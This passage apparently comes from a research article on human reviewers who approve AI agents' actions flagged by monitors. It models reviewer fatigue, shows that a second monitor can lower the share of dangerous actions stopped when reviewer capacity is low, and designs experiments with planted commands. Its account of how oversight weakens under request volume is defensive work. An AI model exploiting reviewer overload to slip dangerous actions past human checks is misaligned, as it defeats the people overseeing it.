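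A system could also track the reviewer instead of assuming a curve. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) base each deferral decision on whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested this with simulated experts, some of whom followed accuracy curves from real people who had labelled images. The method suits tasks where someone soon checks the answers. It would work poorly for rare dangerous commands, because a reviewer could approve harmless ones all day without revealing whether they were paying attention.

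### Adding a second monitor to the model

In Turan's formula, l counts every review, whichever monitor triggered it. Requests from a second monitor therefore draw on the same reviewer capacity as requests from the first, even if the second detects a different hazard.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous. The first monitor sends 30 actions to the person, including nine of the dangerous ones. A second monitor sends 30 different actions, including the remaining dangerous one. The dangerous actions are evenly spread among the requests, and the person follows Turan's curve.

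| Capacity | Dangerous actions stopped with one monitor | With two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

Adding the second monitor does harm when the reviewer's capacity is 25 but helps when it is 50. One monitor and two monitors work equally well at a capacity of about 36, where the reviewer stops 90% of the dangerous actions that the two monitors send them. Even an organisation that knows everything about its monitors cannot tell whether to install the second one unless it also knows its reviewers' capacity.

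Another option is to add a reviewer. If two people, each with a capacity of 25, split the 60 requests evenly, they would stop 9.9 of the ten dangerous actions. One person who fully recovered during a break after 30 requests would do equally well.

The formula depends only on the number of requests. It gives the same answer whether 60 requests come from two monitors or from one with a low threshold, and whether 2 or 50 of them are dangerous. But a reviewer might tire sooner when watching two places, or lose trust when most requests are false alarms. The capacity and the rate of decline would then have to depend on the number of monitors and the share of true alerts.

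### An experiment that could fit the curve

Existing studies of people approving an agent's actions may be too short to show a decline. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, so none would have reached even a capacity of 25 decisions.

A longer experiment could have 200 people each review 150 requests, including three planted commands that look dangerous but do nothing. Researchers would randomly place these at three of six positions, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 100th and 150th. That gives 100 planted commands at each position, enough to estimate reviewers' reliability to within about ten percentage points. A decline as steep as Turan's would be obvious. Researchers would need about 6,000 planted commands at each of two positions to reliably detect a decline as small as the Norwegian radiologists' between the tenth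 and hundredth scans.

Half of the participants should see the list in reverse, so that a confusing command does not always come late. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used data from a trial in which two experts read the same scans in opposite orders, so they could separate the effect of a scan's position in the order from differences between the women scanned.

The researchers should also include harmless commands that look dangerous. A person who stops fewer dangerous commands may have become worse at recognising them, or more reluctant to refuse anything. A reluctant person would also refuse fewer of the harmless ones. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of research on sustained attention, describes the argument that greater reluctance can look like a loss of ability if people hardly ever raise false alarms to begin with.

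Participants should not learn how they did until the experiment ends. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that the feedback airport screeners get on planted weapons may improve detection. Such an improvement is useful at an airport, but it would hide the decline the experiment is meant to measure.

The models treat recovery differently, so some participants should take a break halfway through. Turan's formula includes no recovery, while Zhang and colleagues assume full recovery between sessions. In the English study, the rate at which experts called women back returned only partway to its starting level after a break of 20 minutes or more.

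An experiment could test the effect of a second monitor by having another 200 people review the same requests, with half of the requests coming from a second monitor in its own window. If reliability after 50 or 100 requests was the same in both groups, the number of requests would be enough to predict it. If reliability fell sooner with two monitors, the second monitor would itself be making reviewers less reliable. With 600 planted commands in each group, the experiment could detect an average difference of roughly eight percentage points.

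Someone on their hundredth request has also been working longer than someone on their tenth, so comparing the first two groups cannot separate the effect of the number of requests from that of the time spent. A third group could review the same list at half the pace to help separate them. If reliability depended mainly on time, removing requests would help less than shortening the shift.
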